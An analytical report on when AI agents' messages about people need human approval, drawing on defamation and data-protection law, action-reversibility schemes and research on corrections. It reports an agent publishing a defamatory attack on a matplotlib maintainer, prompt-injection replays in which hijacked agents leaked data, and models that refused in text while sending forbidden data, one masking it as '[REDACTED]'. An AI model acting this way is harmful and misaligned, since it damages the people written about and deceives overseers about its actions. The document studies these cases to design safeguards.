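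The same information can be anonymous to a reader who is less able to identify the person. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU body that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte couldn't see who had written what. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* points out that the earlier *Breyer* case had taken a similar approach. However, the EU body could identify the people when it collected their comments, so it still had to tell them who would receive the data. By the same reasoning, an operator who knows which person a code refers to can't treat the message as anonymous just because the recipient doesn't know.

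The court added that personal opinions are closely linked to whoever holds them. If an agent forwards a customer's complaint about a driver, the text can therefore be personal data about both people.

The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Under the text reproduced in the National Law Review, information would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could identify them. But in October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states wanted to keep the existing definition. They have yet to negotiate with the European Parliament.

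European law does not forbid writing about people, but the GDPR's rules may apply when the text contains personal data. Many of those rules concern ordinary record-keeping.

### Fact and opinion

A reviewer can check records to see whether an applicant has a degree, but not whether the applicant is insecure. Defamation law similarly distinguishes facts from opinions. According to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a US textbook, an opinion usually can't be defamatory unless readers could reasonably take it to imply undisclosed damaging facts. "I think he's a thief" is still an accusation because it implies that the speaker knows about a theft.

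In England and Wales, the defence of honest opinion has three conditions. The statement must be an opinion, it must indicate at least in general terms what the opinion is based on, and the opinion must be one an honest person could have held based on a fact that existed at the time or a fact asserted in certain protected publications. A separate defence covers factual claims that are substantially true.

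Shambaugh told WTOP (*Are you ready for AI to defame you online*, 2026) that the matplotlib agent's post called him a hypocrite, prejudiced against AI and motivated by fear. Calling him prejudiced was probably opinion, since the post truthfully said he had closed the request because an AI sent it, and readers could decide for themselves whether that was prejudice. Calling him "insecure" was a guess about his motives and probably also opinion. The invented details that the post presented as fact would be a stronger basis for a defamation claim.

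A reviewer would need to see the whole discussion to tell what an accusation implies. In test message (c), written for a code review, the agent calls a maintainer "prejudiced". If the discussion is about a rule against AI contributions, readers will probably take this as a complaint about the rule. If a human contributor has just had code rejected, the same word may suggest that the maintainer discriminates against people of a certain race or religion, and that the message's author has evidence.

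It's also unclear whose opinion an agent's post expresses. The English defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion, and an operator who never read the post can hardly have held the view in it. The UK Parliament wrote a different test for defendants who publish another person's statement, but Reingold and colleagues note that an AI agent is not a legal person, so that test may not apply. An operator who read the post and agreed with it might therefore have a better defence than one who left everything to the agent.

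The distinction matters less in data protection law, where personal data includes opinions as well as facts.

### The five messages under each definition

The table assumes that the messages name their subjects and that nobody apart from the intended readers sees them.

| Message | Published, for defamation? | Enough publicity for the private-facts wrong? | Identifiable person? | Fact or opinion? |
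|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Draft accusing a contractor of fraud | Not while nobody has read it | No | Yes, unless the contractor is only a company | Fact |
| (b) Thank-you email to a colleague | No, the only reader is its subject | No | Yes | Mostly opinion, and harmless |
| (c) Public comment calling a maintainer prejudiced | Yes | Yes, but it may reveal nothing private | Yes | Probably opinion, depending on context |
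| (d) Email to an employer about an invented degree | Yes | No | Yes | Fact |
| (e) Post about a councillor's votes | Yes | Yes, but voting records are of public concern | Yes | Fact, and true |

An approval rule that covered only public posts would require approval for the councillor's voting record but not for the degree email, which could do more damage. Because the email is private, nobody besides the sender and recipient is there to object that the claim is false.

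A single reader was enough to harm Sergio Ramirez, for whom the Supreme Court ruling is named. He had agreed terms for a car when the dealership ran a credit check. The credit report wrongly flagged him, and the salesperson refused to complete the sale, saying that he was on "a terrorist list".

The law allows for useful private warnings through a qualified privilege, which protects some communications unless the sender abuses it. This privilege may apply to the degree email because the employer has an interest in the answer. Where it does, the person suing in New Jersey must prove the abuse by clear and convincing evidence, according to New Jersey Courts' *Charge 3.11B*, a model jury instruction. This is a reason to check the email carefully, and perhaps to let it go out if good evidence supports the claim.

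A rule covering every message about an identifiable person would be far too broad, since most emails identify at least their sender and recipient. Under the EDPB guidelines, information can also relate to someone because of its content, purpose or effect, so a note that van 12 arrived late may be about the driver if the firm uses the note to judge the driver's work.

A useful rule needs to consider whether a message is about an identifiable person and how it affects them. It could cover damaging factual claims, the disclosure of private information, and repeated unwanted contact. It can't be limited to false claims, because the check is partly meant to find out which claims are false. Under such a rule, the thank-you note could go out without approval, but the degree email would have to wait until someone had looked at the evidence. The voting record is a borderline case, but a link to the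 official minutes should make it quick to approve.

### A post that only agents read

Some posts have no human readers, at least at first. For example, an agent might accuse someone of fraud on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Whether that post counts as published depends on whether software can be the third party who reads it.

American courts have come close to answering whether a message read only by software has been published, in disputes about credit records. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in 2021 that publication generally requires evidence that someone read a document and didn't merely process it. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Ewing v. MED-1 Solutions, LLC* (2022) that the third party must also understand the defamatory meaning. It found that a credit agency had understood debt collectors' reports, partly because the agency took disputed debts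 into account when assessing people's creditworthiness. A broad reading of that finding might have allowed a company's automated system to count as a reader.

Later rulings made this less likely. In the Seventh Circuit's *Valerie Thomas v. LVNV Funding, LLC* (2025), a debt collector took 29 days to report that a woman disputed a $187 debt. She had no evidence that any person had seen her file in that time, and she lost. The court repeated an earlier ruling that robotic access to data doesn't show defamation unless a person understands what the data means. These cases concerned whether people had suffered enough harm to sue in federal court under debt-collection law, so they don't settle how a libel court would treat an agent's post. But they suggest that an accusation read only by agents doesn't yet count as published under US law.

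A message that no person has read yet may still reach one later, because agents pass things on. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that after the matplotlib post, Shambaugh worried that an employer's HR department might one day ask ChatGPT to review his application, and that ChatGPT would find the post and say he was prejudiced. A person would then read the claim, possibly years after the agent wrote it. If the employer's software rejected him automatically, he could lose the job without any human reading the accusation, and defamation law might not handle that case well.

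An agent also can't be sure its audience is all software, since humans pose as bots on Moltbook. An approval rule should therefore treat a post to other agents like any other post, even if a court might not.

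## How agent systems classify sending and posting

Courts review a message after someone complains about it, but the software around an agent has to allow or block it before it is sent. Developers therefore decide in advance which kinds of action need approval, and most sort actions by how hard they are to undo. Sending a message is serious by that measure, which supports requiring approval. But by the same measure, a message thanking someone is as serious as one accusing them.

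### Reversibility Classes

Reversibility Classes, which Waghmare and Sufi released in November 2026, is the most detailed of these schemes. Its software assigns one of five classes to each action an agent proposes.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
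| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action, so "never act alone" is not a complete ban. By default, the software asks for approval for anything in R2, R3 or R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever rules the agent's application already has.

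An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The principal, the person or agent whose powers are in question, must already be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Suppose an agent rewrites a page on its user's website. A saved copy meets the first condition and the user's password meets the second, but the third fails as soon as a visitor reads the new page.

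A message fails the third condition because its purpose is to reach someone else. Intended delivery to outsiders is therefore always R4, even if the message can be deleted. A correction does not lower it to R2, because R2 requires a limited cost and a result that the principal accepts as good enough. If an agent wrongly accuses a contractor, the operator may be satisfied with a correction that does little for the contractor.

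The scheme is more lenient when a notification is only a side effect, because it classifies the underlying change and ignores the notification. For example, an agent might rename a calendar event to "Disciplinary meeting with Sam", and the calendar might email everyone invited. Renaming the event back is easy, so the action could get a low class even if a dozen people have read the new title. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that clearer guidance is needed on how to distinguish intended disclosure from incidental notification.

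The software chooses a class by looking up the tool in a registry and applying any rules about the details of the request. If an action has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. The software assigns unknown tools to R4. An operator can lower an action's class by recording a reason, unless the action is a disclosure, so the thank-you email stays in R4 even if the operator considers it harmless.

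Waghmare and Sufi also advise that a rule for lowering a class should require a specific safe form, not just the absence of a dangerous-looking keyword. For instance, a database command that starts with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also change it. The same caution applies to prose, since a sentence like "We could find no record of this applicant's degree" contains no hostile words but could still harm the applicant.

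### Testing the classes

The registry covers 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Of these, 333 are in R0 and 115 are in R4. The R4 tools make up about a fifth of the total and more than half of the 203 tools outside R0.

These ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of the new ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. Most of the disagreement was about the middle of the scale. Sufi kept 30 of the sample's 34 R4 tools in R4, but only one of its 31 R1 tools in R1.

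That is mildly reassuring for messages, which belong at the top of the scale. But it isn't an independent check, because Sufi helped write the scheme and approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested the scheme on recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs, marking each point where the software would have asked for approval. In 949 runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, a technique called prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could trace the success to a particular action.

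The version Waghmare and Sufi tested tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the software classifies as R4 any action that could send data out, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. It would have asked about all 29 harmful actions. A simpler rule that asked before writes but not reads would have caught 18. All 11 extra catches came from a simulated Slack workplace and depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such visits as ordinary reading, the number caught fell to 18.

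This rule would have triggered about 1.57 approval prompts per harmless run, almost the same as the simpler rule. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt, so about 85% would have stopped at least once to wait for a person.

All of the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody answered the prompts, so the results can't show whether users would have refused the harmful actions and allowed the rest. The results also concern agents that an attacker had hijacked, which is a different problem from an agent defaming someone on its own initiative or at its user's request.

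### Other ways to sort actions

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* rates external communication, which includes notifying a customer, contacting a third party and publishing, as "hard to reverse", a step short of irreversible. It ranks seventh of twelve classes, below moving funds, filing reports with regulators and changing who has access to a system. That order suits a bank better than it suits the person a message is about. A bank that pays the wrong account can at least give the customer the same sum again, but an applicant who loses a job because of a message has no such exact remedy.

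The list also depends on a distinction between internal and external writing. It counts case notes, tickets and updates to customer records as internal, and rates internal writing "reversible". But a false case note can get an employee fired even if it never leaves the company. The same class includes opening a pull request, which is a proposed code change. At a bank, only colleagues would see the request, but anyone could read the one MJ Rathbun sent to matplotlib and the agent's comments on it.

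Dividing work among several agents can make the classes even less clear. One agent may have permission only to draft, and another only to send what it receives. Together they can write and publish accusations, though neither appears able to do so alone. The paper recommends recording and testing what the whole system can do.

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, sorts actions into just two classes, reversible and irreversible. An action is reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent copy. Sending an email or posting publicly counts as irreversible.

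Under Metere's design, whether an irreversible action needs a person's approval depends on the skill the agent is using. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for a type of task, such as producing a newsletter. If nobody has verified the skill, every irreversible action needs approval. If a trusted reviewer has signed a statement that the skill uses only the powers on its list, which can include "publish", the software approves those powers automatically and keeps a log.

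Metere wants to avoid flooding people with prompts that they approve without reading. The approach suits a skill that does much the same thing every time, but a skill that publishes text produces new text each time it runs. Even if a reviewer correctly certifies that a newsletter skill posts only to the company's newsletter, next week's issue could still contain a false claim about a former employee.

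MCP has a simpler system. A tool's maker can attach hints about whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data or interacts with the outside world. Under the standard, developers should not rely on hints from a source they don't trust.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and 118 tools received a different class from the one in the registry. Of the 98 tools with usable hints that the registry lists as R4, 25 received a lower class, including 10 whose hints marked them as read-only. The registry may be wrong about some of these. Either way, the hints describe the tool, so an email tool has the same hints whatever the agent writes with it.

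### OpenAI's confirmation rules

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. When OpenAI wrote its safety rules, it graded actions by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome and by potential "harm to the user or others", which includes harm to the person a message is about.

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five included an email to the wrong recipient. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask the user for approval before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and estimates that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On a test set of 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

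For its successor, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent asked 99.9% of the time before "high-stakes communications". The card doesn't define that phrase, but the email about the applicant's degree would presumably qualify.

At 99.9%, one such message in a thousand would go out without a prompt, which is a good result for a safeguard that relies on the model. But the figure measures only whether the agent asked, so the test counts a case as a success even if the user clicks "yes" without reading the email.

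OpenAI at first trained a single confirmation policy into its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the company switched to two policies, one from OpenAI for high-risk actions and one that developers can write. A developer could use the second to require approval for any message that accuses someone. Another could presumably use it to reduce prompts that OpenAI's policy doesn't require.

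The current guidance described in the opening section tells developers to confirm before an agent sends, posts or otherwise represents the user to a third party. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of the guide from the time of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, contains the same rule. This is the closest the guidance comes to a rule about speaking to other people, but the third party is whoever receives the message. For the degree email, that is the employer, and the rule would apply in the same way if the email weren't about a person.

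The wording also assumes the agent speaks for its user. MJ Rathbun blogged under its own name and its operator stayed anonymous, so it's debatable whether the agent was representing anyone. The word "posting" probably covers the blog anyway.

A separate OpenAI rule comes closer to protecting the person being written about. It tells developers that an agent should never guess or make up sensitive data, and should use only values the user has provided or authorised. OpenAI's sample instructions include "photos or files about a person" in sensitive data, along with legal, medical and HR information. Read literally, the rule would forbid an agent from inventing a finding about an applicant's record.

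The rule is meant to protect the user, though. The sample instructions define transmission as sharing "user data" with a third party, and the user can consent to it in advance. An accusation the agent pieced together from public web pages might not count as user data.

OpenAI also suggests asking for one confirmation to cover several well-defined risky actions that are about to happen. That makes sense for deleting ten files, but if an agent has prepared 300 emails to strangers, as the AI Village agents did, one click could send hundreds of messages that nobody has read.

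Routine messages can be controlled more strictly. OpenAI's main computer-use guide describes a feature called Decisions, in which the application supplies a fixed set of complete actions and the model only chooses among them. A shop could write and approve a standard apology for late deliveries, and the agent could choose it but couldn't add a remark about the driver. This doesn't work for messages that have to be different each time.

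According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all tool use by customers' Astra agents for misaligned behaviour, which roughly means the model acting against what people intended. OpenAI also found that, in realistic browsing and office tests, Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting round controls. This kind of monitoring might catch an agent that attacks someone unprompted, but it is less likely to help when the user wants the attack, because the agent is then doing what it was told.

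### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Confirmation rules that rely on training depend on a model's behaviour with tools matching what it writes. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether the two match in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated tools in six settings, such as drug trials, finance and employment, and asked for data that each setting's rules prohibited. They then used fixed rules to check whether the model had requested a forbidden action and whether its final reply was a refusal.

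Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which a model refused in text but also requested a forbidden action, even though they had instructed the models to check that every action was authorised. All six models did this at least once. When the instructions instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and requested a forbidden action in 211 of them (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

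The safety instructions increased the share of runs with no forbidden requests from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Claude did better partly because it often used no tools at all.

The refusals that Cartagena and Teixeira counted came after the model had finished using its tools, so in some cases the model may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. Refusing at that point can still prevent most of the harm when the task is to retrieve data, but not when the task is to send an email, because the email has already been sent.

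GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced private details in its reply with "[REDACTED]" but included the real details, such as Social Security numbers, in the tool request. A user who read only the reply would think the agent had protected the information. An approval prompt therefore needs to show the exact text and recipient in the tool request, not the model's description of them.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking forbidden requests in the software around the models. All six models then included less personal data in their replies, but they made forbidden requests about as often as before, so the block has to work every time.

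None of this measures how often agents send harmful messages. The tests covered retrieving and exporting data, most of the requests were deliberately improper, and newer models have since replaced the six tested.

### Classifying the five messages

Applied to the five test messages, the schemes give the following results.

| Message | Reversibility Classes | Twelve action classes | Two-way split | OpenAI's computer-use guidance |
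|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Draft accusing a contractor of fraud | R1, while nobody else has seen it | Fully reversible | Reversible, if the software can restore the mailbox | No need to ask before saving |
| (b) Thank-you email to a colleague | R4 | Unclear, since the email is internal | Irreversible | Ask |
| (c) Public comment calling a maintainer prejudiced | R4 | Hard to reverse | Irreversible | Ask |
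| (d) Email to an employer about an invented degree | R4 | Hard to reverse | Irreversible | Ask |
| (e) Post about a councillor's votes | R4 | Hard to reverse | Irreversible | Ask |

The fraud accusation is probably the most serious of the five texts, but it gets the lightest treatment, which is right because nobody has received it yet. The thank-you email and the degree email are both in R4. This is also correct, since the colleague can't unread the thank-you email, but putting both in the same category doesn't help the operator decide which one deserves a closer look.

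If the principal is the whole company rather than one employee, a colleague arguably isn't an outsider, and an email between two members of staff might fall outside R4. An email accusing another employee of theft would then fall outside it too, because moving the line between inside and outside changes the class of all emails between colleagues, regardless of their content.

None of this is a flaw in the scheme, since Waghmare and Sufi state that reversibility is no substitute for judging how severe an action is or whether anyone authorised it. An R4 rating is therefore not a sign that a message is dangerous.

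An operator could still require approval for all four sent messages. This rule is simple, and an agent can't get round it by wording an accusation politely, but someone would have to approve every thank-you note and every change of meeting time. In the replay, 85% of tasks would have stopped for approval. That figure is only a rough guide to the burden, because most of those tasks were customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, and involved changing bookings and orders more than writing to people.

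### Which schemes consider the content or the subject

The schemes take some account of where a message is going. Reversibility Classes can use the recipient's address, and Metere's design allows written rules about the details of each request. Neither has a class based on what a message claims about someone.

The financial services paper comes a little closer. Each profile records the agent's effect on customers and markets and the range of people it could affect. But these ratings describe the agent as a whole, so a bank's agent that sends both payment reminders and fraud warnings has one profile, which would not single out a warning that names an innocent customer. A rating based on the range of people affected could also understate the harm done by the degree email, which affects only one person.

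Some of OpenAI's rules directly consider the people a message is about, but they prohibit certain actions by the model or the user rather than specify when the agent must ask for approval. Its conditions for Operator barred people from using it to "defame, bully, or harass others". ChatGPT agent had to refuse tasks that invade someone's privacy, such as finding personal information that people would expect to stay private, and OpenAI reports that it did so 98.5% of the time in tests.

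Refusal works for requests that are always wrong, but it's a poor fit for the degree email because it may leave an employer with an unqualified surgeon. Sending the email without checking may ruin an honest applicant. Asking a person to look at the evidence first is the obvious middle course, but none of these schemes lists damaging claims about people as a reason to do so.

Developers could add such a category fairly easily. Metere describes the list of powers as a minimum that others can extend, and OpenAI already lets developers write their own confirmation policies. Applying the category is harder. Software can usually tell from the tool and the recipient that an agent is about to send an email. Waghmare and Sufi deliberately keep AI models out of the step that assigns a class, so the same request always gets the same class. But a person or a model has to read the email to tell whether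 it makes a damaging claim about an identifiable person, and either will sometimes get it wrong.

Sorting actions by whether they can be undone can at least reduce how much text needs checking. The software could let the agent save drafts and edit private files freely, and give only outgoing text a second check for what it says about people. Four of the five test messages would get that check.

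## Whether a published statement can be taken back

The classification schemes treat a sent message as irreversible, or nearly so. How accurate this is depends on what someone wants undone. The subject of a false post may want the page and all copies deleted, and may also want readers to stop believing the claim and reverse anything they did because of it. Deleting the page takes seconds, but an employer who read it last week may already have hired someone else.

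### The page and its copies

Whoever controls a website can easily delete a page from it, and visitors to that address then get an error. But they may not delete it. MJ Rathbun left its attack on Shambaugh online, and Shambaugh couldn't delete it because it was on someone else's site.

Deletion can also remove too much. In file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever other people had added since. Similarly, deleting a discussion thread removes the accusation along with any reply from the person accused.

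Other computers may have copies of the text by the time the page is deleted. Browsers and the delivery networks behind many websites keep temporary copies, called caches, so that pages load faster. A search engine keeps an index of the page's words and may keep showing the title and a line or two until its crawler, the program that visits pages, finds the page gone. Archives such as the Wayback Machine save pages so that they outlast the originals. If a site is kept in Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, an ordinary deletion leaves the text in the project's history.

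Readers make copies too. A simple repost on a social network usually disappears when the original is deleted, but a screenshot doesn't. HIIG notes that search engines indexed the attack on Shambaugh and journalists picked it up. Some of the copies probably help him, because they include his side of the story and preserve evidence of what the agent wrote.

AI systems can pick up a published statement through web search or through training. A chatbot with web search fetches pages when someone asks a question, so it should stop finding a deleted page once the search index is updated, although it may still find articles that quote it. Training is harder to undo because it adjusts the numerical weights that the model uses for all its answers, and deleting the page later doesn't change them. The developer can leave the page out of the next model's training data or filter the current model's answers,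 but a filter may miss the same claim in different words. Models are more likely to retain text that appears many times in their training data, so deleting a post before other sites repeat it can still help.

### How fast claims and corrections travel

False claims spread quickly long before agents could post them. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied fact-checked stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, point out that a later analysis of the same data qualified the findings. False stories did reach more people, but true and false stories that reached the same number of people spread in much the same pattern. The data also cover only fact-checked stories, and few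 accusations against private individuals are fact-checked.

Some of the best evidence on corrections comes from Community Notes, where volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write notes adding context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X eventually displayed a note on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened without the note, the researchers compared each of these posts with a weighted mix of posts that had followed a similar path but never had a note displayed. After a note appeared, new reposts fell by 46.1% and new views by 13.5%. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because much of the audience had already seen it. The averages imply that a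 noted post got about 1.7 million of its 2.7 million views before the note appeared.

Notes that appeared within 12 hours of a post cut its total reposts by about a quarter, while those that took 47 hours or more cut them by 0.1%. The late notes were also associated with a 13.6% increase in new views, possibly because they drew attention to posts that people had stopped reading. Someone who finds an old and mostly forgotten accusation therefore has a reason to hesitate before asking for a public correction.

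Most notes have arrived too late to have the larger effect. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed about 1.8 million notes. A post's first helpful note appeared after a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. Raters never reached a verdict on 88.5% of notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports similar delays for health posts, with a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

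AI has since made Community Notes faster and larger. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86% since September 2025. In the largest feed of candidate posts sent to these writers, half are at most about three hours old, and a tenth are at most nine minutes old.

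People still decide which notes appear, and a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it. The largest AI note writer therefore skips many posts that too few people are likely to see. This uses volunteers' time sensibly, but it leaves out a false post with 200 readers about a private person, even if those readers include everyone the person works with.

A note mainly informs people who see the post after the note appears. X has alerted users who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note, but not users who only read the post. Miller and colleagues also cite a finding that notes roughly double the odds that the author deletes a misleading post. Deletion depends on the author noticing the note and caring about it, which is doubtful when the author is an agent that nobody is watching.

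### What readers go on believing

Even if every reader sees the correction, the claim can still affect their judgements after they learn it was false. Psychologists have found this in their research and call it the continued influence effect.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) used a standard version of the experiment with 435 people. Participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then said there was no evidence against the company. In experiments like this, people typically still agree to some extent that the company was responsible. One explanation is that the company's guilt accounted for the dead fish, and removing it leaves a gap in the story. Corrections tend to work better when they offer another cause.

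On average, a claim still has a small effect on people's judgements after it has been corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of −0.05 between exposure to a corrected claim and later judgements, where zero would mean that corrections removed the claim's influence completely.

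Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful correction. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, challenged an earlier meta-analysis that had concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science failed on average. They argued that it had pooled two different effects. The first compares people who saw a correction with people who saw only the false claim, and by that measure corrections clearly help, by about 0.39 standard deviations. The second compares people who saw a correction with people who never saw the claim, and shows how much of the claim's influence remains. The combined result was near zero because the remaining influence roughly matched the influence that corrections had removed. Chan and Albarracín (2025), who wrote the meta-analysis, defended the pooling in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues.

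A correction can leave someone who has been falsely accused much better off than they would be without it, but still worse off than if nobody had accused them. They would care about both comparisons, but only the second tests whether the harm to their reputation has been reversed.

Most of this research concerns events or science, and accusations against people might work differently. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) reports three experiments in which negative information about politicians continued to affect attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls these effects belief echoes.

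The dissertation behind that article, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes two kinds of belief echo. An affective echo is a bad impression that remains after the reader learns the claim was false. In a cognitive echo, the reader accepts that the claim was false but infers that other bad things about the person are more likely to be true. For example, an employer might accept that an applicant's degree is real and still wonder why anyone questioned it.

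*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from two online experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans in the main analyses. Participants read mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Some candidates were accused of misconduct and then cleared by a second post, and others were never accused. Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than the unaccused ones, by about half a standard deviation immediately afterwards and about a quarter two days later. They were also less likely to vote for a cleared candidate over an unaccused one. The ratings were lower even when participants correctly remembered which posts they had read, so forgetting the refutation doesn't seem to explain the difference.

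Other experiments suggest that people can drop a false accusation entirely. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about 300 people, who read 27 statements about a man called John. One statement was damaging, and for some participants a later statement retracted it. The researchers detected no lasting effect on how much people liked John when the retracted claim was that he had an affair with his best friend's wife or that he cut down his neighbours' tree. When the claim was that he kicked his dog in the head, about a fifth of the drop in his likability remained after the retraction. The combined result was inconclusive, and the researchers suggest that the true effect may be very small.

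A claim may also last longer if it fits what people already believe. In one of Thorson's experiments, a false allegation that a candidate had taken money from a convicted felon did lasting damage only among participants from the opposing party. An agent's accusation might similarly be hard to correct if it matches a stereotype about the person accused.

All of these experiments made correction easier than it usually is, because every participant saw a clear retraction, generally within minutes. But the participants knew almost nothing else about John or the candidates, whereas a real person's friends and colleagues may never believe the accusation. The evidence supports expecting some damage to remain in some cases, but not the common idea that corrections are useless.

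An operator who learns of a false claim should correct it quickly from the account that made it, rather than leave the correction to the person it was about. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, and worse after a delay or when people have seen the claim repeatedly.

A claim's influence also depends on when readers learn who made it. Hey and colleagues attributed the accusation to either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The journalist's version had more lasting influence, but only if participants knew the source before they read it. This suggests that a label saying "written by an AI agent" should be on a message from the start, since adding it afterwards may do little. But the experiment didn't test AI authors, and HIIG argues that automated text can seem more objective than a person's, so even an early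 label might not make readers more cautious.

### Takedown, correction and delisting

The law and the platforms offer several remedies, and most of them work on the page or the links to it.

In England and Wales, a court that has ruled for the claimant in a defamation case can order a website's operator to remove the statement. By then the post may be months or years old. Earlier readers may not learn that it was removed, so they may go on believing the claim.

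Readers can learn of an error from a retraction if they come back to the article. When Ars Technica withdrew its article with the invented quotations, it explained in an editor's note that Shambaugh had never said them. If the site had quietly deleted the article, people who had read it would have had no reason to doubt the quotations.

A right of reply lets a person respond to a claim about them in the place where it appeared. French and German law give people this right against newspapers, among others, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar Florida law in 1974. A reply reaches some of the same audience, though readers must then decide which account to believe. Shambaugh replied on his own blog, so his reply did not reach readers who saw only the agent's blog.

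The GDPR's right to erasure lets people in the EU require an organisation to delete personal data about them in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation had no lawful basis for using it. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it that the person wants links and copies erased. This is one of the few remedies aimed at copies, but it won't get every screenshot deleted. The right also doesn't apply where publication is necessary for freedom of expression and information, which would probably protect the post about the councillor's votes.

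Search delisting makes a page harder to find but doesn't remove it. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Google had to stop showing links to old newspaper notices in searches for a Spanish man's name. The notices, about an auction of his property for debt, could stay on the newspaper's site. A delisted page can still appear in searches for other words, and the court later held that EU law doesn't require search engines to delist worldwide. In the case Shambaugh worries about, where an employer looks up an applicant's name, delisting could keep the post out of the results if the employer's AI tool relies on a search engine that has removed the link. A tool that reads the site directly would still find the post.

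These remedies do little about a private email, because there is no public page to take down or search result to remove. The applicant accused of inventing a degree could ask an employer in the EU what data it holds about them, but would first have to suspect that someone had sent the employer an email about them.

None of the remedies undoes what readers have already done. The employer can't easily dismiss the person it hired instead. A court may award the applicant money, but that doesn't restore the lost job.

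### Holding a message before it goes

An "undo send" button stops a message before anyone outside has received it. Gmail, for instance, can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses send, and if the user cancels in that time, the email becomes a draft again. This is a true reversal because it meets Waghmare and Sufi's condition that no outsider has seen the change.

A sent email can't always be taken back. Outlook's recall function tries to remove an email from the recipient's mailbox, but it generally works only within one organisation, and the recipient may have read the email before it is removed.

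For an agent that works unattended, the hold would have to be much longer than 30 seconds. If the software had kept each of MJ Rathbun's blog posts private until the next day, the operator could have read the attack and deleted it before it harmed Shambaugh. A day's delay would matter for few blog posts by agents, but a warning about an unqualified surgeon who starts work tomorrow would need a faster check.

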